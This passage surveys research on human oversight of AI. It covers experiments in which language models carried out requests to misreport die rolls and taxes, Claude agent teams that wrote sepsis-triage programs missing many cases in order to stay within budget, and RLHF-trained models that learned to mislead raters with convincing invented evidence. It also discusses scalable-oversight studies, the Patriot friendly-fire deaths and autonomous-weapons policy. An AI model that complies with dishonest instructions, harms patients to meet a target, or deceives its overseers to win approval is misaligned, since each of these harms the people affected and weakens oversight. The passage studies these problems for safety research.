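Delegation can also change what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people to report ten die rolls they saw in private. Participants earned the number they reported for each roll in cents, so an honest participant would make about 35 cents on average, while someone who always reported a six would make 60.

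The first study randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

| Who reported | What the person did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Entered each result | about 95% |
| Machine | Set a rule for what to report after each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| Machine | Picked one of three sets of example reports to train it | about 50% |
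| Machine | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first study, so the effect does not depend on forcing people to delegate.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicitly a person has to ask for a lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say "report a six when the die shows a two". This explanation fits the difference between rules, examples and goals, but it doesn't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote rules, which are just as explicit as a false report. The researchers had not expected that drop. Acting through a machine may make cheating easier even when the instruction is explicit.

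The machine in these studies had no aims of its own and did roughly what its user asked, but the team was less honest than similar people acting alone. The machine would have passed a check on whether it follows its user's wishes, because the users wanted the extra money, which came at the researchers' expense.

### Agents that refuse

People can refuse tasks that others delegate to them. To compare human and machine agents, Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for both. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned more if they complied. The machine agents were language models from 2023 and 2024.

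Machine agents obeyed requests for full cheating more often than human agents did. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of these requests, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. In this task and a second one about tax, human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40%, although refusing cost them money. Participants did not clearly ask machines to cheat more often than they asked people, and they described about a quarter of their instructions as requests for some cheating.

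People asked for full cheating in roughly 15 of every 100 instructions. Machines that obey 95% of such requests would carry out about 14 of those 15, while human agents would carry out four to six. A human subordinate is therefore a check on the person giving orders, and replacing that subordinate with a machine can remove the check without anyone deciding to remove it.

In the tax task, participants earned money and then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. The models obeyed only about 60% of requests to declare nothing, perhaps because evading tax is more obviously wrong than misreporting a die roll. In this task, participants did ask machines to cheat slightly more than human agents, telling them to declare an average of 82.9% of the income, compared with 85.0% for humans.

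The researchers also added warnings to the models' instructions. The most effective warning explicitly prohibited the specific kind of cheating and came directly after the user's request. To rely on this method, a company would have to anticipate every kind of misconduct. Newer models may respond differently to bad instructions, but the honesty rates in the first two studies don't depend on this because they came from people's own choices.

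Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found this in a game where players had to contribute enough between them to avoid a shared loss. Players in that game benefited when the group succeeded, whereas participants in the die-roll task gained only by cheating. The paper also recounts an experiment in which people who chose a human agent to share out money tended to pick one who would give little away. Delegating to a person can therefore weaken a sense of responsibility too.

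### Diffusion among AI agents

Responsibility can also diffuse in teams made up only of AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one AI agent working alone with a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers). All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model and cooperated towards a shared goal.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost

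(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient,

while the budget covered treatment for only 14. The agents had to choose between overspending and missing at least half of the cases.

Teams chose the budget more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and about five or less for the other two models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

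Srinivasan and colleagues used another Claude model to read the agents' transcripts. On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm if they noticed it. The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, in percentage points, averaged over models. The last column shows how much of that gain remained after the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing.

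| Arrangement | Gain | Gain remaining |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a safety lead and a safety document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers. It was responsible for making the whole system safe and was allowed to change any file, including other agents' work. The safety document was a set of requirements that the manager wrote before dividing up the task. The document did not make agents test more, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts. The gain from the group chat could be due to chance.

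Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible, or requiring them to report concerns to the manager. When every agent is responsible, each may assume that another will act.

The evidence that diffusion caused the gap is good but not conclusive. The researchers did not randomly assign agents to test or fix anything, so runs with more testing may also have differed in other ways. In the news task, testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. The experiments also used only Anthropic's models.

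The results show a weakness in a common way of adding human review. A person who approves eight pieces of code separately may find nothing wrong with any of them if the danger appears only when they run together. Someone has to test the combined code and have the power to change any part of it. No people took part, so the results can't show whether a person in the team would check less, or whether a human safety lead would do as well as an AI one.

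A human lead might have no more time to read everything than Sumner had when translating Bun. Giving that person the title of safety lead without more time or better tools would risk creating a moral crumple zone.

### The Patriot deaths of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically or with an operator's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

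A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry published its findings on the Tornado in 2004. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot's criteria covered such missiles worldwide and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had lost power.

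The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on reacting quickly and trusting the system rather than on spotting false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had incomplete information about nearby aircraft. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado because of its changing course.

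The crew could have held fire, but they had too little information, time and relevant training, so their approval was close to a nominal check. Blaming them alone would have treated them as a moral crumple zone, but the board largely avoided this by listing faults in the software, training, procedures and equipment. The term "responsibility gap" does not fit well either, because people had chosen the broad criteria and sent the battery into action without all its radios.

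In its 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board noted that the system rarely faced a real missile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would still have produced about four false alarms, compared with nine real attacks. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more awareness and control, although a slower response would make the system less useful against a large missile attack.

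### Knowing a little about AI

Training soldiers to understand AI might protect them against automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested how knowledge of AI relates to trust in it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from a person or an AI.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was greatest among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Whether people changed their answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser's competence was described.

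The participants came from the general public, and no aircraft was in danger. The researchers also did not assign people to learn about AI, so those who already knew a little may have trusted it more for other reasons. The result is still a reason to test whether a short course makes soldiers better at rejecting wrong advice or only more comfortable with the software.

### Reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza

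In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Their main sources were six unnamed intelligence officers. They reported that Lavender at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. Officers said the army approved wide use of the system after an internal check of a sample found it wrong in about 10% of cases.

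One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups' members were men. This check would catch an error only when the software had selected a woman. An innocent man who had a similar name to a militant, or had been given a militant's old phone, would pass it.

The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether a person was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

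The report relies on anonymous sources, and outsiders have no complete records to check it against. The denial directly disputes the report's account of what the software did. It gives less information about how long officers spent on each case, because a rule requiring independent examination does not show that the examination took place.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could go through a list of 37,000 in about 206 hours, or just over five 40-hour weeks. At one hour per name, the same list would take 37,000 hours, or more than 18 years of full-time work. To review every name properly, an army would have to assign many more analysts or attack far fewer people.

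If the report is accurate, commanders also set a goal when they accepted an error rate of 10%, because they were deciding how many people it was acceptable to target by mistake. An officer with 20 seconds to approve a name can reject that name, but can't change the error rate, the number of strikes or the time allowed for each.

### American policy in 2026

US policy does not require a person to approve every target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and compliance with the law of war. An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks points out that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

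According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive's definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Under these definitions, an officer who accepts a computer's suggestion after 20 seconds has still selected the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software and decisions leading to an attack as a weapon system, which would bring more of that chain under the rules.

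The government began to change its approach in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

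On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have been made public as of early December, so the 2023 wording remains the best guide to current policy.

The memorandum also says that no company may be able to disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. Commanders have good reason to want this rule, since a supplier could otherwise withdraw a system during a battle. But it removes one outside check and leaves the power to stop a system with the chain of command. The memorandum holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties and calls for systems that people can monitor and correct.

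Some members of Congress worried that the Pentagon would move too quickly. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would manage the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Two days earlier, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a draft defence bill with more detailed requirements. As Liang describes it, the bill would require:

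- a way for operators to supervise a system, intervene and end its operation;
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target;
- a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The bill would also have the Pentagon study whether using AI erodes essential military skills, the problem Bainbridge described. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. The Senate text supports wider use of autonomous weapons, so the dispute is mostly about the conditions for using them.

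In October, a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The department is also expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a memo in early December that set deadlines for establishing it.

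### Whether approval still matters

The article in War on the Rocks argues that talk of keeping a human "in the loop" is misleading because it suggests continuous human supervision, which many conventional weapons have never had. A commander who launches a missile may have no control over it afterwards, but is still accountable for deciding to launch it. On this view, the judgment that matters comes before release, when a person decides where, when and against what to use the weapon.

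The law gives this argument some support. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the duty to verify is widely regarded as part of customary law, which binds all states. Software can't be put on trial for breaching that duty. Requiring a person's approval also gives that person a chance to refuse, and human agents in the die-roll and tax experiments often did refuse, even at a cost to themselves.

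Critics reply that approval loses its value if the person has no time to verify anything. They raised this at a hearing in Washington in September, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. A signature would still identify somebody to blame, but that person might know nothing about the target beyond the software's output, and would not have done the verification the law requires.

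Both arguments can be right, because identifying who is answerable is different from catching errors. An approval given in seconds may establish who is answerable but fail to catch errors. It can also provide the false reassurance that Green warns about.

How people can oversee these decisions depends on why they have so little time. A Patriot crew may have a minute because a missile would arrive soon after, so people have to exercise most of the useful judgment earlier, when they set the classification criteria, limit where the system may fire and train the crew to recognise false alarms. A strike on a suspected militant at home seldom has such a deadline. If officers have 20 seconds to review one, it is usually because commanders want more targets than their analysts can verify.

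Whoever set the pace should share responsibility for a rushed approval. To judge whether an officer had a real chance to stop an error, an investigator would need records of how many cases the officer handled, how long each one took and how many the officer rejected. The investigator would also need to know whether rejecting targets had consequences for the officer. The Senate's proposed records of how software selected each target would help explain the machine's part in the error.

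## People and AI jointly checking AI output

An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds might catch more errors with an hour. Extra time helps less when the AI is better at the task than the person checking it. This is a problem for AI developers, who use people's judgments of a model's work to train and test later models. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways to keep supervision reliable as models match and then surpass the people supervising them. One proposal is to give those people AI help, so that a human-AI team does the supervising.

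### How training can reward convincing errors

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. If raters miss some kind of error, nothing in this training corrects it. The training may even make such errors more common if a model can learn to give convincing answers more easily than correct ones.

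Mitchell and colleagues warned of a loop like this in coding agents but did not measure it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues had measured one in small models two years earlier (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a short program. Raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

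The reading task was run with two sources of ratings. The training barely made the models more accurate in any of the three cases, but raters approved more of their work.

| | Reading, ratings of similar arguments | Reading, public votes on chatbots | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
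| Wrong outputs that raters approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

In the first reading case, raters misjudged 58.5% of the outputs, which is worse than chance. The trained models produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read but passed the few simple tests that raters tended to write. Raters spent at least as long on the new outputs as on the old ones, so a lack of effort does not explain the change.

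When Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less, which suggests that the flawed ratings caused the problem. In the programming task, though, the training signal was only a stand-in for human approval. It rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because raters checked programs in much the same way. The models were small and the raters were rushed, so the experiment does not show how large the effect is in current systems. The effect may also be hard to detect, since a method that was almost perfect at finding deliberately planted flaws in another model did little better than chance on these unplanned ones.

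### Early experiments with AI help

Methods for supervising superhuman AI are hard to test when nobody knows the right answers. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used a design called sandwiching to get around this. Researchers pick a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people do the task with the model's help, and the researchers score their answers against the experts' answers.

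Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, as well as questions about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to consult. They could chat with a model that often made mistakes.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Vote of four people, each with the model | 78% | 86% |
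| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Human-AI teams did much better than either people or the model alone. Participants learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked it to quote the story so that they could check its answers, or restarted the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself.

These results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person in each group who had done better unaided than the model. The design called for people who knew less than the model, but this exclusion also removed the participants the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the right answer after every question, which a real supervisor could not. They were also overconfident, since the group's vote on an exam question was right only 81% of the time when it was at the scale's maximum confidence.

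In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticize code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code, so each piece had at least one known bug. CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than experienced programmers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. But it also reported many more faults that were trivial or did not exist.

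In the teams, a programmer started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The teams' reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and more thorough than those of unaided programmers. They contained fewer invented or trivial faults than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than the unaided programmers' reviews. Programmers often deleted comments and less often added any, so they contributed mainly by filtering.

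A critic that lists more faults will find more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. The researchers could adjust CriticGPT to favour either thoroughness or accuracy, but human-AI teams achieved a better combination of the two than CriticGPT alone at any setting tested. This is a limited form of complementarity, because the teams did not find more bugs than CriticGPT alone.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without the criticism, a second rater marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The first group included only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the gap overstates how much its comments helped people notice problems. CriticGPT may still be useful for deciding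 which answers people should recheck.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

The clearest success with a stronger AI comes from *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study by Google DeepMind researchers. They asked people and a fact-checking AI whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% and a majority vote of human raters on 80.6%. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI scored only 60.5%, while people scored 71.3%. Giving people those 280 sentences and leaving the rest to the AI therefore added

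(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points,

for a total of 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, which flatters the result slightly, but a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

They then tested nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict scored about 86% when the AI was right, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the AI's search results and quotations from web pages scored 79.3% when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% without help, and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Evidence without a verdict was the only kind of help that improved raters' judgment when the AI was right without harming it when the AI was wrong.

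The whole system reached 91.3% with committees of raters who saw this evidence. Practice may account for some of that gain, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, raters did so much better unaided that the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them worse. The system reached 90.3% in that round with unaided raters.

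### Other kinds of task

Xu and colleagues tested whether these gains extend beyond fact-checking. Their 1,886 items also included difficult exam questions, long documents and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. They left 300 items out of the routing test because the model, GPT-5-mini, got almost all of them right. On the 952 items used for the final scores, the model was right on 68.9% and committees of people on 49.9%. The best rule for routing each item to either the model or a committee scored 69.3%.

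That gain of 0.4 points is about four more correct answers, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance. People were rarely right when the model was wrong, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to those cases. On the deception items, its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all.

Xu and colleagues also offered people help on the items where the model was least confident. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points on items the model had got right but only 5.3 on items it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from people adopting correct answers that the model could have given without them.

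In another approach, the model split each question into subtasks and gave people the ones it was unsure about. This seemed to work for finding facts and reading long documents, but it produced no correct answers on the 17 deception items in the final test. The model created subtasks about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the AI giving the advice was behaving suspiciously. People who rely on an AI to define their task may miss the most important question because the AI leaves it out.

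### Fewer corrections with help

In October 2026 Shi and colleagues published a larger test with tasks closer to AI safety. In it, 416 raters judged 3,957 items. They had to decide, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or whether an agent was secretly doing something harmful while doing its assigned work. Each item received three ratings without help and three with each of two kinds of help. The most common answer in each set of three became the committee's answer.

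Unaided committees were nearly as accurate as Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and people had plenty of room to improve on Sonnet, where the opportunity was 12.7%.

One kind of help showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short argument. The researchers put the answers in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence to avoid steering raters towards its top answer. The other kind used Gemini to break a question into subtasks. Gemini filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could change, and left the others blank. It then broke the unresolved parts down further or combined the answers into a response for the rater to review.

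On items that Sonnet got wrong, committees were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the candidate answers. On items that Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the subtasks. On items the models got right, it rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points. For every 1,000 items, these results correspond to the following numbers of correct committee answers:

| | No help | Sonnet's candidate answers | No help | Gemini's subtasks |
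|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, committee right | 127 | 71 | 132 | 80 |
| Model right, committee right | 498 | 546 | 493 | 565 |
| All correct committee answers | 625 | 617 | 625 | 645 |

The "no help" columns show the same ratings, split by whether Sonnet or Gemini was right. Committees that worked through subtasks were more accurate overall but corrected about 40% fewer of Gemini's errors. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have counted the subtasks as a success. Both kinds of help also made people worse at spotting danger in one set of detailed robot plans. Unaided committees judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans correctly, compared with 81.2% when they saw candidate answers and 84.9% when they worked through subtasks.

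On one set of deception items, raters who chose from a list of candidate answers picked the right one only 11% of the time when it was on the list but Sonnet favoured a wrong one. They could not see which answer Sonnet favoured, so they probably found Sonnet's argument for that answer more persuasive. In one conversation, an AI gave an answer that assumed the user was male and then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called the denial deceptive, but two of the three who read Sonnet's arguments called it honest.

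Splitting questions into subtasks was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks on questions about different cultures. Most sessions had no blanks, so raters mainly reviewed Gemini's answers. The method could also hide a correct answer. On one question, which asked for the name of a Danish film director, Gemini was right by itself. But the raters saw only its subtasks, and three raters followed different clues to three different wrong directors.

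These comparisons between conditions are observational, because Shi and colleagues collected the ratings in separate studies and cannot show that they assigned raters to conditions at random. All the unaided ratings for the robot tasks came from just 11 people, so a few careful raters could have made a large difference. The AI helpers also had no web access, even on factual questions where the comparison models had it.

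However, the same pattern appeared with both kinds of help, and also in the fact-checking study when raters saw a verdict with reasons. The help therefore probably did reduce corrections, although the size of the effect is uncertain. Rishub Jain had a leading role in all three of these recent projects, so a replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

### Choosing between separate answers

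A developer could avoid this problem by collecting the human and AI answers separately and then deciding which to use. Shi and colleagues tried this in 260 configurations, which varied the task, the human-AI pair and the way of measuring confidence. For each configuration, they reported the routing rule that did best on the test items. Even with that advantage, routing scored 0.3 points below the better of the two sources on average.

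This comparison is demanding because the better source varied from task to task, and a developer would not always know in advance which it was. Routing between Sonnet and unaided committees scored 68.0%, slightly better than the 67.0% from using Sonnet for everything. But perfect routing would have scored 79.1% on the same items.

Routing depends on a confidence score that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time. The figure for Gemini is 68%, and chance would give 50%. On 39 unsafe robot tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave a wrong answer all five times it was asked, so a rule based on agreement among its answers kept the wrong ones.

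The researchers also trained several tools to estimate confidence from the internal state of Qwen, a smaller model, but none consistently beat the better single source. They gave another model written rules about which questions suit people, based on Xu and colleagues' findings, but routing by those rules did no better on average than using the AI alone. This suggests that people's advantages in one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

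### Human judgment and a second model

A second model would be cheaper than a committee of people, but its errors are more likely to match those of the first. Shi and colleagues measured this overlap with a correlation that equals 1 if two sources are right on exactly the same items and 0 if their results are unrelated. It was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 between people and a model. Perfect routing between the two models would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78% to 79% between a model and people. Committees also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall.

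Low overlap can arise by chance, so it does not prove that people know something the model lacks. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss is right on half of a model's errors. If the model is wrong 35% of the time, the coin is right where the model is wrong on about 17% of questions, a larger opportunity than the committees' 12.7%. A team could not use that opportunity, because nothing indicates when the coin is right. Not all of the items in the study were yes-or-no questions, but some of the committees' apparent opportunity may still be luck. The oracle ceiling counts lucky guesses as if a team could recognize them.

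Consistent patterns in the errors are better evidence. On one group of robot tasks, committees correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused two that committees accepted. Sonnet correctly accepted 15 safe tasks that committees refused, and committees correctly accepted one that Sonnet refused. In another task, an AI trader reported to its manager after receiving insider tips. Committees correctly judged 31 of these reports honest that Sonnet called deceptive, and made the opposite mistake on two.

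Differences this lopsided are unlikely to be due to chance. They may partly arise because people and Sonnet need different amounts of evidence before they object. If so, a developer might correct some of Sonnet's errors by changing its instructions. That would be cheaper than hiring raters, but somebody would first have to notice the pattern, and the comparison with people revealed it.

*Human-AI Complementarity* also argues for keeping people involved because they are by definition the better judges of human preferences. This is true of a person's own preferences, but raters usually have to judge what somebody else would want, and they are not automatically good at that. One of Shi and colleagues' tasks was to judge which of two chatbot replies the original user had preferred. On the test items, unaided human committees agreed with the user 46% of the time and Sonnet 53%. The task left out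 earlier parts of the conversation, which may explain why neither did well.

### Whether complementarity is within reach

Shi and colleagues conclude that complementarity is a feasible engineering target. Their own results show that people and models often fail on different items, which is necessary for complementarity but not enough. Neither kind of help preserved people's corrections, and routing captured little of the possible gain.

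The size of the opportunity also depends on which tasks the researchers chose. They required a screening model to score below 70% on each dataset, and the most common reason they rejected a dataset was that it was too easy for models. People would have fewer errors to correct on those easier tasks. Stronger models than Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were also available by October 2026. Better models may leave fewer errors for people to correct, although the remaining errors could be more serious.

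The fact-checking study is the best support for the optimistic view. A simple change to what raters saw made them more accurate without making them copy errors. However, the study covered only one task, and the benefit disappeared with practice. Complementarity looks achievable on some tasks, but nobody has yet shown a reliable way to produce it on the safety tasks that matter most here.

Several designs remain untested on those tasks, such as showing raters the AI's evidence but not its verdict, or having them record an answer before they see any advice. Shi and colleagues want researchers to try both on errors the model makes confidently, because routing by confidence would never send those errors to a person. They also suggest routing methods that account for how help changes people's accuracy, and AI that produces tests or small steps people can verify when they could not find the answer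 themselves. Xu and colleagues add that domain experts might do much better than the lay raters in their study, especially on specialized questions.

A more direct test of a critic would train models on ratings made with and without its help and then compare the models. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal evaluation but found it too expensive. Help that raises raters' overall accuracy could still fail this test. If raters repeat the model's own errors, as they did more often with help in Shi and colleagues' study, training on their ratings could reinforce those errors. Researchers could start with small models and known answers, as Wen and colleagues did, and measure whether training makes the models' wrong answers easier or harder for unaided people to catch.
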